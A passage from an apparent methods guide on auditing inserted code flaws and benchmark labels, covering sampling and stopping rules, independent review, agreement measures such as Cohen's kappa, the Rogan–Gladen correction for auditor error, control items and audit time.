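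Stopping early also distorts the estimate of the rate. Suppose a team audits 50 flaws from a pool with 5% noise. If it finds at most one bad flaw, it stops and publishes. Otherwise it blames bad luck, audits 50 more and publishes the result for all 100. It will publish a rate of 2% or less about 30% of the time, compared with 12% for a team that always audits 100. This happens even though no verdict is made up, because the team extends the audit only when the first result looks bad.

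Stopping at the first bad flaw exaggerates the noise rate. If a team does this and then divides one by the number of audits, it will report an average of about 16% for a pool whose true rate is 5%, because finding a bad flaw early produces a very high estimate. A team that only needs to pass or fail the pool can safely stop once it has found more bad flaws than its plan allows, since the pool has already failed. But it shouldn't publish the share found so far as an estimate of the noise rate. The FDA also lets inspectors stop at that point, but cautions that they may lose information about how common the problem is.

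The simplest protection is to write down the number of audits before starting and then complete them all. A team that wants the option of stopping early should set the stages and their limits in advance, or use a method designed for early stopping, such as the one in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. Stopping because money or time has run out is harmless if the auditors worked through the sample in random order and the results so far did not influence the decision.

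## Running the review and settling disagreement

Once a team has drawn its sample, at least two experts should judge each flaw without knowing each other's verdicts. They then compare verdicts and settle any disagreements.

Zhang and Chen (2026) followed this pattern in *VulValidate*, but they reviewed vulnerability labels in Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, the datasets of security fixes described earlier, rather than inserted flaws. An AI agent had tried to trigger each vulnerability by running the code, and had confirmed some labels and rejected others. Zhang and Chen then reviewed 581 of these decisions themselves. They drew 300 confirmations and 281 rejections, sampling each group at random within each dataset.

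The two reviewers worked through the same checklist separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They didn't see the agent's verdicts until the discussion was over. They also didn't know which group a case came from, so neither could safely assume that a label was right.

Zhang and Chen helped write the criteria, so they may have overlooked the same problems as the agent that applied them. They also worked from evidence that the agent had collected, and a recorded crash is a strong hint that the agent confirmed the label. They don't report how often they agreed before the discussion. A team auditing inserted flaws can do better by recruiting outsiders, letting them run the code themselves and publishing their first verdicts.

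### Recruiting and training auditors

Auditors need to know the subject of the work as well as the programming language. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues were experienced Python programmers, but they sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as how a particular library works. An auditor without that knowledge may miss a real flaw or believe a false description of the library's behavior.

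Nobody should audit flaws they inserted. The same contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent reviewers did, and would probably be just as generous about their own bugs.

For *HaPy-Bug*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) had six programmers label the changed lines in 793 Python bug fixes. Three people labelled each fix, including at least one of the more experienced programmers. The researchers prepared ten model answers in advance, held weekly meetings about difficult cases and advised everyone to label no more than 20 bugs a day. In an audit, reviewers should discuss a flaw at such meetings only after everyone assigned to it has judged it, so that their verdicts stay independent.

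A pilot shows whether the auditors understand the form the same way. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019) reports that two researchers labelled 5% of their data and then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a score on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was close to 0. After a training session, it rose to 0.82, though this second check included the cases they had just discussed. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) reports a similar improvement on new cases. Two people who tried to reproduce bugs had a kappa of 0.55 on the first ten and, after two meetings, 0.89 on the next ten. Ten cases are too few for a precise score but enough to reveal a badly worded question.

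The flaws in the pilot should not count toward the estimate if their verdicts led the team to change the form.

The form can also push auditors toward an answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) warns that when one answer takes more work than another, for example because it requires a written justification, people tend to choose the easier one. On the audit form above, auditors must give a concrete failure to call a flaw genuine and an explanation to call it not genuine. This makes *undecidable* the easiest verdict, so the team should look into any auditor who uses it unusually often.

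### What the auditors need

Besides the materials listed with the audit form, auditors need a working environment in which they can run both versions, because reading the code is often not enough. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a programming-competition problem without running any code. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The experiment did not test how much running the code would have helped, but one run on the right input can settle many such cases.

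Auditors also need enough of the surrounding program. One entry that Zhang and Chen examined contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access was in the missing part, so the extract ran without error. An auditor who received only the extract could reasonably have rejected a real vulnerability.

Each auditor should get the flaws in a different random order. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If everyone works in the same order, the same flaws always get the least attention.

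### Whether to show the reference description

The reference description saves auditors time, but it also suggests an answer. Of the two list edits shown earlier, `[0] * n` is harmless and `[[]] * n` is a real bug. An auditor who first reads that every position in the list now refers to the same object may accept the harmless edit as a flaw. Without the description, an auditor may check only that the buggy version returns a list of the right length, and miss the bug. The estimated noise rate therefore tends to be too low when auditors see the description and too high when they don't.

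Readers certainly miss errors when nobody points them out. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to medical questions and tried to plant factual errors in some of them. In 35 passages where they expected to find a planted error, neither the first readers nor an AI judge had reported one. (In some of these, the planting may simply have failed.)

There is also good evidence that suggestions influence people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers leaned toward a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would do the same. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) suggests that they do. Experts who saw automatic suggestions agreed more on one of its two datasets and showed signs of bias on both. On one dataset, the bias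 persisted after the suggestions stopped. Agreement among auditors who have all read the same description is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of annotators who received good suggestions did not become less critical over time. One group accepted 73% of the suggestions early on and 72% later, and the other accepted 68% and then 69%, though they may have been equally biased throughout. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) recounts an older study of grammatical labels, in which people who corrected a program's output were more consistent and more accurate than people who labeled from scratch. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which a comment naming one bug did not make code reviewers more likely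 to miss other kinds, and even reminded them of bugs they don't usually look for. But the comment was true, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers would have believed a false one.

The best compromise is to do both, in this order:

1. The auditor sees the two versions with the differences highlighted, but no description, and answers the form's first three questions.
2. The software saves these answers and then shows the description and labels.
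3. The auditor answers the last two questions and may revise the earlier answers. The software keeps both versions.

Highlighting the differences removes most of the searching, and with it the main reason to show the description early. Similarly, the medical experts who settled disputes for Cecil and Freedman judged a passage, read other people's comments about possible errors, and then revised their verdict.

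An auditor who changes a verdict to *genuine* after reading the description should have to supply a witness. A witness is easy to supply if the description revealed a real failure that the auditor had overlooked. If the auditor can't supply one, the description may only have been persuasive.

### Mixing in work without a flaw

If 95% of the sampled flaws are genuine, an auditor who answers "genuine" every time will be right 95% of the time. Auditors soon notice this and may stop looking closely. The remedy is to include some work with no inserted flaw.

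Unaltered work is suitable when auditors read a research paper or a mathematical solution on its own. When they compare two versions of a program, they would see at once that the two were identical, so the team needs decoys instead. These are edits it knows are harmless, such as a renamed variable or a rewritten line that compiles to the same code. Each decoy also needs a plausible description of a bug, or the auditors will recognise it as a decoy in the second step.

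In an audit of 300 flaws with a noise rate of 5%, an auditor who always answered "genuine" would be right 95% of the time. Adding 60 decoys would lower that to 79%, which is probably enough to keep auditors alert without adding too much work. Auditors should know that the sample contains decoys, but not how many.

Decoys don't count toward the noise rate. The team should check each decoy carefully, because unaltered work can contain natural errors, and an auditor who reports such an error and gives a witness is right.

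### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of flaws on which two auditors give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "genuine" will usually agree even if neither has read the code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each auditor had given the same number of each verdict as they actually did, but at random.

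Suppose two auditors judge 100 flaws. They agree that 92 are genuine and 2 are not, and they disagree on the other 6, each rejecting 3 that the other accepts. Their raw agreement is 94%. Each has called 95 flaws genuine and 5 not genuine, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

The table compares this with two other samples in which the auditors also agree on 94 of 100 flaws and split the other 6 evenly.

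| Both say genuine | Both say not genuine | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |
| 92 | 2 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| 94 | 0 | 94% | 94.2% | −0.03 |

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), for example, two people agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report contained a summary, but their kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one.

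Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled at random. In the example, D_o is 6% and D_e is about 9.5%, so alpha is also 0.37. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows any number of auditors, missing verdicts and ratings on a scale, but it has the same problem when one verdict dominates. Two medical experts both judged 114 disputed passages for Cecil and Freedman and agreed on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05.

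Two accurate auditors can have a low kappa simply because most of the flaws are genuine. If each auditor is right 97% of the time, independently of the other, their kappa will be about 0.88 when half the flaws are genuine but 0.59 when 95% are. The usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, are therefore a poor guide to the auditors' accuracy unless the share of genuine flaws is known.

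Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 in the example. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends it for lopsided data, but cautions that kappa's verbal labels do not apply to it. But *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that AC1 nearly equals the raw agreement when almost all the shared verdicts are of one kind, so it adds little.

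The 0.37 also reflects real disagreement. The auditors agree that most of the pool is fine but not on which flaws are bad, and the audit exists to count the bad ones. Between them they rejected 8 of the 100 flaws, but they agreed on only 2 of those. The score is fragile, though, since kappa would have been 0.52 if both auditors had rejected one of the six disputed flaws. A team should publish the four counts behind the score so that readers can calculate any agreement measure they like.

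### What published agreement figures show

Kappa is more informative in audits of security datasets, because the auditors reject about half of the labels. The two reviewers in the audit by Croft and colleagues had a kappa of 0.63. The two in the audit by Risse and colleagues agreed on 82% of functions, with a kappa of 0.64.

Both teams had also judged the same 70 functions from Big-Vul. Zhang and Chen found that the teams' final verdicts agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.55. The published figures imply that both teams accepted 24 labels and both rejected 30. Croft and colleagues alone accepted 14, and Risse and colleagues alone accepted 2.

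Careless mistakes would probably have split more evenly than 14 to 2. That imbalance suggests that one team was applying a stricter rule, as Risse and colleagues were. Each team had also already discussed its internal disagreements, which should have removed many individual slips. Two auditors can check their own verdicts the same way. If one of them made nearly all the disputed rejections, they should compare their definitions before arguing about individual flaws.

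The AI agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 Big-Vul functions (kappa 0.55), about as well as the other human team did. It agreed less well with Croft and colleagues, on 43 of 63 (kappa 0.36). These comparisons leave out the functions on which the agent reached no decision, which may well have been the hardest.

The wording of a question also affects agreement. The CriticGPT contractors agreed most on whether a critique had caught the bug named in the reference description, and less on whether the critique was comprehensive, invented a problem or contained a nitpick. McAleese and colleagues suggest that the first question was more objective. They also suspect that low agreement on code without a reference bug explains why critics trained only on such code did much worse. An audit should therefore ask about specific, checkable things. But the contractors assumed that the named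 bug existed, so auditors who have to decide whether it does may agree less.

High agreement can also come from software that fills in labels before annotators review them. Przymus and colleagues report an excellent kappa of 0.83 among three annotators, using Fleiss' version for more than two people. But their software had labeled every line beforehand, and in the typical bug fix at least 94% of lines needed no correction. The annotators may have agreed because most of these labels were right, but three people who left every label alone would have agreed perfectly.

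### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The team should find out why the auditors disagreed about a flaw before settling the disagreement. The examples below use the online shop from earlier, where orders of £50 or more ship free.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirement | The altered code rejects negative totals, and only one auditor thinks it should accept them | Decide the rule, add it to the definition and recheck earlier verdicts |
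| Severity | Both auditors see that an order of exactly £50 now pays for shipping, but one thinks this too minor to count | Record severity separately, and give examples of the smallest failure that counts |
| Missing context | The auditors don't know whether totals can include fractions of a penny | Find the code that supplies the total, or record the flaw as undecidable |
| Plain error | One auditor never tried an order of exactly £50 | Run the witness on both versions and correct the verdict |

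A new rule can make an answer wrong even if the auditors agreed on it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, when three specialists graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Some of the specialists had used a distance limit twice the official one when deciding whether deposits in the eye were serious. Once the team noticed, the specialists reassessed every image that the condition might have affected.

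Counting the causes of disputes is also useful. If most disputes come from unclear requirements, the team needs a better definition, and hiring more auditors won't help much. If many come from plain errors, the auditors may be tired, rushed or badly matched to the work.

### Votes, discussion and senior judges

A majority vote among three auditors is quick and needs no meeting, but two auditors who missed a problem can outvote the one who noticed it. Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of their three specialists with the grades the specialists reached after discussing every disagreement. The majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that they recognised after discussion, and individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. The comparison favours discussion somewhat, because it treats the discussed grades as correct. But it makes sense that people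 who have overlooked a tiny spot will change their minds when someone shows it to them.

A witness plays the same role in a code audit. If two auditors think an edit is harmless but the third has an input on which only the altered version fails, the third is right about the change in behaviour, regardless of the vote. Voting also takes more work. Three auditors have to make 900 judgements to cover 300 flaws, while two auditors who agree on 94% of the flaws make 600 and then have 18 disputes to settle.

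Discussion also carries the risk that the more senior or confident person wins. Written reasons help prevent this. The reviewers who worked for Risse and colleagues added a short explanation to every label before they compared notes. When only one of them could decide within the time limit, they discussed the function and reached a joint decision every time. This may mean that the one who had decided usually had a good reason, or that the other usually gave way.

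If discussion fails, a senior judge can decide. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist settled disagreements about patients' records. The specialist saw both annotators' answers side by side, with the evidence for each, and could choose either or give a third. If one annotator had answered and the other had abstained, the specialist checked the answer instead of accepting it by default. In *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019), a panel settled disputes over whether a report described a bug. At least one member was new to the case, and the earlier labels were anonymous, which made it harder to defer to a respected colleague.

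A senior judge can be wrong too. Cecil and Freedman used medical experts to settle other people's disputes, and those experts disagreed on 19% of passages.

For most audits, the two auditors should probably discuss each dispute using their written reasons and witnesses, then send any unresolved disputes to a judge who hasn't seen those flaws before. The judge should also get a few flaws the auditors agreed on, mixed in with the disputes, because both auditors can make the same mistake. The team should keep the original verdicts, since the final ones don't show how much the auditors disagreed.

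### Flaws that remain undecided

Some flaws will remain undecided even after a judge reviews them. Herbold and colleagues describe a panel that follows the rule "innocent unless proven guilty", so a doubtful report keeps its label as a bug. In a noise audit, such a rule would tend to overstate the share of genuine flaws, as would leaving out the doubtful ones.

Zhang and Chen's results show how much this choice matters. They sorted the agent's 300 confirmations by whether the evidence supported them, contradicted them or was insufficient. The last two columns give the noise rate if all the cases with insufficient evidence are real vulnerabilities, and if none are.

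| Dataset | Supported | Contradicted | Insufficient evidence | Lowest noise rate | Highest noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 92 | 3 | 5 | 3% | 8% |
| PrimeVul | 91 | 6 | 3 | 6% | 9% |
| DiverseVul | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| All | 273 | 9 | 18 | 3% | 9% |

The noise rate among the sampled confirmations is therefore between 3% and 9%. Weighting the three datasets by their numbers of confirmations changes the range only slightly, to between 2.3% and 9.3%. DiverseVul has the lowest noise rate of the three if the undecided cases are real and the highest if they are not, so publishing only one of its two figures could make it look like the best or the worst dataset.

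Teams should report both figures, with a confidence interval for each. If the 300 confirmations were a simple random sample, the 95% Wilson intervals would be 1.6% to 5.6% for the lower figure and 6.3% to 12.8% for the higher one. Reviewing more confirmations would narrow these intervals but would not close the gap of 6 percentage points if a similar share remained undecided. The extra time would be more useful for resolving the 18 undecided cases, for example by recovering missing code or asking someone who maintains the project.

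## Correcting for auditors' mistakes

Auditors can agree about a flaw and still be wrong. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a deeper review of the 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The share is probably lower among the tasks that the model solved easily, but at least 16% of the whole benchmark had passed the first review with a serious problem.

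When few flaws in a pool are bad, wrongly rejecting genuine flaws matters more than accepting bad ones. Suppose 2% of a pool is not genuine, and auditors catch all of these flaws but also wrongly reject 3% of the genuine ones. In a sample of 1,000, they correctly reject 20 flaws and wrongly reject about 29. They report a noise rate of 4.9%, more than twice the true rate. Even a 3% error rate has this effect because there are 49 genuine flaws for every bad one, which gives auditors far more chances to make this mistake.

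### How often people misjudge harmless edits

People can misjudge even flaws they wrote themselves. In the equivalence duels of the Java game Code Defenders, players had to defend their own mutants against the claim that they were equivalent, meaning harmless. Straubinger and colleagues report that players accepted this claim for 1,000 mutants, of which only 342 were equivalent and the other 658 were real faults.

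There are good reasons to expect better results from professional auditors. The players were students, although most were near the end of a bachelor's degree. They also had an incentive to concede quickly, because they could not submit new mutants until a duel was over. Players who conceded lost the points they had earned for the mutant, but some may have thought this worthwhile. One class, `IntHashMap`, accounts for 379 of the 658 wrong concessions. Without it, the creators were right about half the time (287 of 566).

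The same players made fewer mistakes outside the duels. In games with two of the classes, they had to state whether each mutant was equivalent when they submitted it. They labeled fewer than 2% of the real faults as equivalent, but they labeled 20% of the equivalent mutants in one class and 42% in the other as real faults. An outside auditor might do worse, since these players had just written the mutants themselves.

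In an early experiment on the same question, Acree (*On Mutation*, 1980) had two competent programmers each classify 200 mutants of four COBOL programs as equivalent or not. They worked from the source code, with no time limit, and had to classify every mutant.

| | Real faults marked equivalent | Equivalent changes marked as real faults |
|---|---|---|
| First programmer | 18 of 126 (14%) | 23 of 74 (31%) |
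| Second programmer | 14 of 126 (11%) | 26 of 74 (35%) |
| Both | 32 of 252 (12.7%) | 49 of 148 (33%) |

Straubinger and colleagues quote these results as 12% and 33%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a modern audit. Acree had already used tests to remove most of the obvious faults, so the remaining ones were hard to judge. The programmers also had to choose a verdict without consulting anyone or testing further, and nobody would hold them responsible for mistakes. Their error rates varied a lot between programs. The first programmer made 16 of the 18 mistakes about real faults on a single program, on which the second made only one.

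### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explains how to adjust it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' answers.

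For an audit, let *p* be the true noise rate and *q* the share of sampled flaws that the auditors reject. Let *s* be the share of non-genuine flaws that they recognise as such, and *t* the share of genuine flaws that they recognise as genuine. Auditors reject some flaws correctly and others by mistake, so on average

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

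With the rounded COBOL rates, *s* is 67% and *t* is 88%, so the auditors would reject 12% of the flaws even if all of them were genuine. If 500 of 10,000 flaws are not genuine, the auditors will reject 335 of these and 1,140 of the 9,500 genuine ones. A true noise rate of 5% therefore appears as about 15%, and more than three quarters of the rejections are mistakes.

Now suppose that auditors with these error rates reject 60 of 400 flaws, or 15%. The corrected estimate is

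(0.15 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.55 ≈ 5.5%

Auditors' mistakes can make a pool look better or worse than it is. Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out, which in this notation is (1 − t) / (2 − s − t). The raw rate is too high if the true share of flaws that are not genuine is below this point, and too low if it is above. The point is about 27% for the COBOL rates, but 1.2% for auditors who reject almost no genuine flaws (t = 99.5%) and miss many bad ones (s = 60%). If 5% of a pool is not genuine, the latter auditors will report about 3.5%.

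The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the observed 15% is 1.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55 raises it to 3.2 points, even if the team knows *s* and *t* exactly. The 95% Wilson interval for 60 of 400 runs from 11.8% to 18.8%, and after correction it runs from just below zero to 12.4%. To restore a standard error of 1.8 points, the team would need about 1,300 audits.

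The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed error rates. If the team uses the exact COBOL result of 12.7% instead of 12%, the estimate falls from 5.5% to 4.2%.

### Learning the error rates

A team can measure *s* and *t* by mixing control items, whose right answers it knows, into the audit. The harmless decoys that keep auditors alert can also serve as controls for *s*. Controls for *t* are genuine flaws that the team has already confirmed. Both kinds of control should look the same as the other flaws, and neither counts toward the noise rate.

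Controls should go through the whole procedure, including discussion and any senior judge. If the noise rate is calculated from final verdicts, the error rates must be too, because a single auditor may make many mistakes that the second auditor catches.

When *s* and *t* are themselves estimates, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·t(1 − t)/m_g + p²·s(1 − s)/m_b ) / (s + t − 1)

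where *n* is the number of audited flaws, m_g the number of genuine controls and m_b the number of non-genuine ones. Lee and colleagues use this formula, with small adjustments, to calculate confidence intervals. When *p* is low, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about *s* hardly matters and most of the controls should be genuine flaws. In the COBOL example, 100 controls of each kind give a standard error of 6.5 points. With 180 genuine controls and 20 harmless ones, it is 5.4.

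The next table shows how much depends on the auditors. It assumes 400 audits and a true noise rate of 5%.

| Share of bad flaws recognised (*s*) | Share of genuine flaws recognised (*t*) | Observed noise rate | Standard error if *s* and *t* are known | Standard error with 180 genuine and 20 harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 1.1 points | – |
| 90% | 99% | 5.5% | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
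| 80% | 97% | 6.9% | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 67% | 88% | 14.8% | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |

The correction works well when auditors make few mistakes, but that is also when it is least needed. When auditors are as error-prone as the COBOL programmers, it mainly shows how little the audit has established. A team with such auditors should improve the review before paying for more audits.

Instead of using controls, reviewers can take a second, deeper look at some of the accepted and rejected flaws. Suppose the auditors reject 60 flaws and accept 340. More experienced reviewers then re-examine all 60 rejected flaws and a random 85 of the accepted ones. They uphold 20 of the rejections and find that one of the 85 accepted flaws is not genuine. Since they checked a quarter of the accepted flaws, they estimate that about four of the 340 are not genuine. The estimated noise rate is (20 + 4)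 / 400, or 6%.

This calculation doesn't need *s* and *t*, though the team can work them out from it (about 83% and 89% here). Reviewing only the rejections could never have raised the estimate. The accepted flaws are also the main source of uncertainty. One bad flaw in 85 is compatible with a true share of up to 6.4%, which would mean about 22 bad flaws among the 340 instead of four.

A deeper review can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks. Both covered the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as potentially broken. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27% of the full set). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were classed as broken (34%). Neither review covered the 445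 unflagged tasks, so any problems the filter missed would raise both figures.

### When the correction fails

The corrected estimate is negative whenever auditors reject fewer flaws than their assumed error rate alone would produce. With the COBOL rates, 40 rejections in 400 give an estimate of −3.6%. This could happen by chance with a perfect pool, but a clearly negative estimate means the assumed rates are wrong. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, carries a similar warning about estimates below zero or above one.

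PRMBench shows why a team should not borrow the COBOL rates. Its volunteers rejected fewer than 8% of about 620 mathematical items, or at most 50. If they had wrongly rejected 12% of the genuine errors, they would have rejected about 74 items even if every error had been genuine.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar. Its classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the correction gives a negative estimate if the classifier labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The study sets negative estimates to zero, which is sensible for a final figure. A team auditing flaws should also publish the uncorrected rate, because readers could otherwise take an error rate of zero as evidence that every flaw in the pool is genuine.

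Controls that are easier to judge than the flaws in the pool make the auditors look too accurate. This can easily happen because the simplest way to confirm that a flaw is genuine is to choose one that fails an obvious test. Suppose the auditors recognise 99% of the genuine controls but only 96% of the genuine flaws in the pool, and recognise 80% of the non-genuine flaws in both groups. If the true noise rate is 5%, the corrected estimate will be 8.6%. The controls should therefore include flaws from the same pool that the team took a long time to settle.

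Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the share of bad items in the controls is very different from the share in the pool, as long as the auditors' error rates are the same for both sets. A team can therefore use 90% genuine controls without knowing the pool's noise rate.

A judge's error rates can differ even on similar material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. For one judge, s + t − 1 was 0.38 on one model's biology answers but 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this value, so at 0.09 it multiplies any sampling error by about 11. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores, a comparison favoured the wrong model with high apparent confidence. In some simulations, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

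These were AI judges, but human auditors could also find one injector's flaws harder to assess than another's. A team that compares injectors should measure auditors' error rates separately for each one. Fiedler's simulations also support reviewing the actual sample more deeply. In them, PPI++, a method that uses correct labels for some of each model's own answers, gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

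### Requiring evidence for each verdict

A team can make auditors' mistakes less likely, rather than correct them afterwards, by requiring the witness or reason called for on the audit form. Anyone can run a witness on both versions of the program and soon discover a mistaken claim that the edit changed its behaviour. Auditors can still misread a requirement or accept a false description, so controls remain useful for those mistakes.

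A claim that an edit is harmless needs an argument that covers every permitted input. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) give a good example of this in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*. They judged 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects, found 215 equivalent ones, and recorded for each of the 215 why no test could expose it.

| Reason | Share of equivalent mutants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The changed code never runs | 2% | The edit is in a block that runs only if `DEBUG` is true, but `DEBUG` is permanently false |
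| The code runs, but the change makes no difference to the program's state | 67% | A loop condition changes from `start != strLen` to `start < strLen`, but `start` counts up from zero in steps of one and never passes `strLen` |
| The state changes, but no output does | 31% | A variable gets a different starting value, which the program overwrites before using it |

A second auditor can check this kind of argument line by line. In the loop example, the argument would fail if something else in the loop could increase `start` beyond `strLen`. The auditor can also see what a written argument assumes. Kushigian and colleagues accepted some edits to Java's `equals` methods as harmless because programmers usually follow a convention when writing these methods, and they acknowledge that this assumption could occasionally be wrong. Only one person judged most of the mutants, and the team discussed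 about 2% of them, so the study doesn't show how often two people would accept the same argument.

Software can sometimes prove that a mutant is equivalent. A mutant that compiles to the same code as the original program must be equivalent, but only 11 of the 215 equivalent mutants in this study did so. Ten simple rules that the team wrote after studying the mutants covered 63. People still had to explain why most of the rest were equivalent.

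An auditor's failure to find an input that exposes a flaw does not by itself prove that the flaw isn't genuine. One Code Defenders mutant replaced `startsWith("--")` with `contains("--")` in a function that removes the two hyphens from the front of an option. An auditor could try `--help`, `--version` and dozens of other ordinary options without seeing a difference. But given `pre--fix`, the original returns it unchanged, while the mutant removes the first two letters.

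Players often missed inputs that would have exposed real faults. Straubinger and colleagues count 775 mutants that survived a test their creators wrote during a duel to expose them, and 334 of these (43%) were real faults. However, the published totals match the number of duels only if 441 mutants survived instead of 775, which would raise the share to 76%.

When most flaws in a pool are genuine, most of those without a witness may be genuine too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flaws are harmless, and auditors find a witness for 90% of the other 950. That leaves 145 flaws without a witness, of which 95 are genuine and 50 are harmless. If the auditors count all 145 as harmless, they will report a noise rate of 14.5% instead of 5%.

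The team should therefore leave flaws with neither a witness nor a convincing argument as undecidable, even though it can then give only a range for the noise rate in its sample. That range depends only on evidence that other people can check, whereas a corrected estimate depends on *s* and *t*.

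## What auditing subtle flaws costs and how to spend less

An auditor who must supply a witness, or an argument that none exists, may need a minute for one flaw and two hours for the next. A few slow flaws can use up much of the budget, so a team should look at measured audit times before deciding how many flaws to audit.

### Measured times

Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, timed a task similar to the first question on the audit form. They took 140 mutants that had passed all the tests of seven Java programs. For each one, they either wrote a test that exposed it or concluded from the code that it was equivalent. This took 14 minutes and 28 seconds per mutant on average, and 130 minutes at most.

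Other figures are higher. Yao, Harman and Jia (2014) spent six person-months classifying 1,230 mutants for *A study of equivalent and stubborn mutation operators*, according to Straubinger and colleagues. At 160 hours a month, that is about 47 minutes each, though person-month figures are rough. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues took a median of around 50 minutes per piece of code, but their job was harder than an auditor's because nobody told them which bug to look for.

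Meta's audit is evidence against this, since only 10 of its 381 mutants needed noticeably longer thought. However, its mutants were often trivial and its definition was lenient.

| Study | Task | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Schuler and Zeller | Decide whether a mutant that passed every test is equivalent, and write a failing test if it isn't | Mean of 14.5 minutes |
| Yao and colleagues | Decide whether a mutant is equivalent | About 47 minutes |
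| McAleese and colleagues | Find the problems in some code and write a critique | Median of about 50 minutes |
| Foster and colleagues | Decide whether a mutant is equivalent under a lenient definition | Not timed, but obvious in 97% of cases |

None of these tasks matches a full audit. The mutant studies didn't include checking whether a requirement was broken or a description was true, which takes extra time. But many inserted flaws come with a failing test, so the auditor doesn't have to search for an example that exposes the flaw. A pilot of 20 or 30 flaws is therefore a better guide to audit time than any published figure.

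The team should plan with the pilot's mean time per reading, because the total time is that mean multiplied by the number of readings. The median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take. Schuler and Zeller's slowest mutant alone took about 6% of their total time.

### What makes a flaw slow to judge

Sometimes an auditor has to read code far from the edit to tell whether a flaw is genuine. In one of Schuler and Zeller's examples, a mutant changed an operator in a condition that the program checks only when the variable `newLineProposed` is true. The edit looks like a bug but changes nothing, because the program sets that variable to true in only one other place, and only when the original condition already holds.

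Mutants in larger programs can take longer to audit because there are more places to look. They took 7 minutes on average in the smallest program, which had about 2,000 lines, and 29 minutes in the largest, which had about 95,000. Size isn't the only factor, since mutants in two programs of roughly 20,000 and 26,000 lines averaged 8 and 20 minutes, respectively.

A failure that needs a rare input or a long series of steps is also slow to find. Qi and colleagues found that AI agents, too, were less likely to produce a working witness when more of the program had to run before the bug appeared. The agents did worse on faulty logic and on wrong values passed through the program than on misused library functions.

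Missing knowledge can delay an audit in different ways. An auditor who doesn't know a library has to read its manual, and one who finds no written requirement may have to ask the project's maintainers and wait for a reply.

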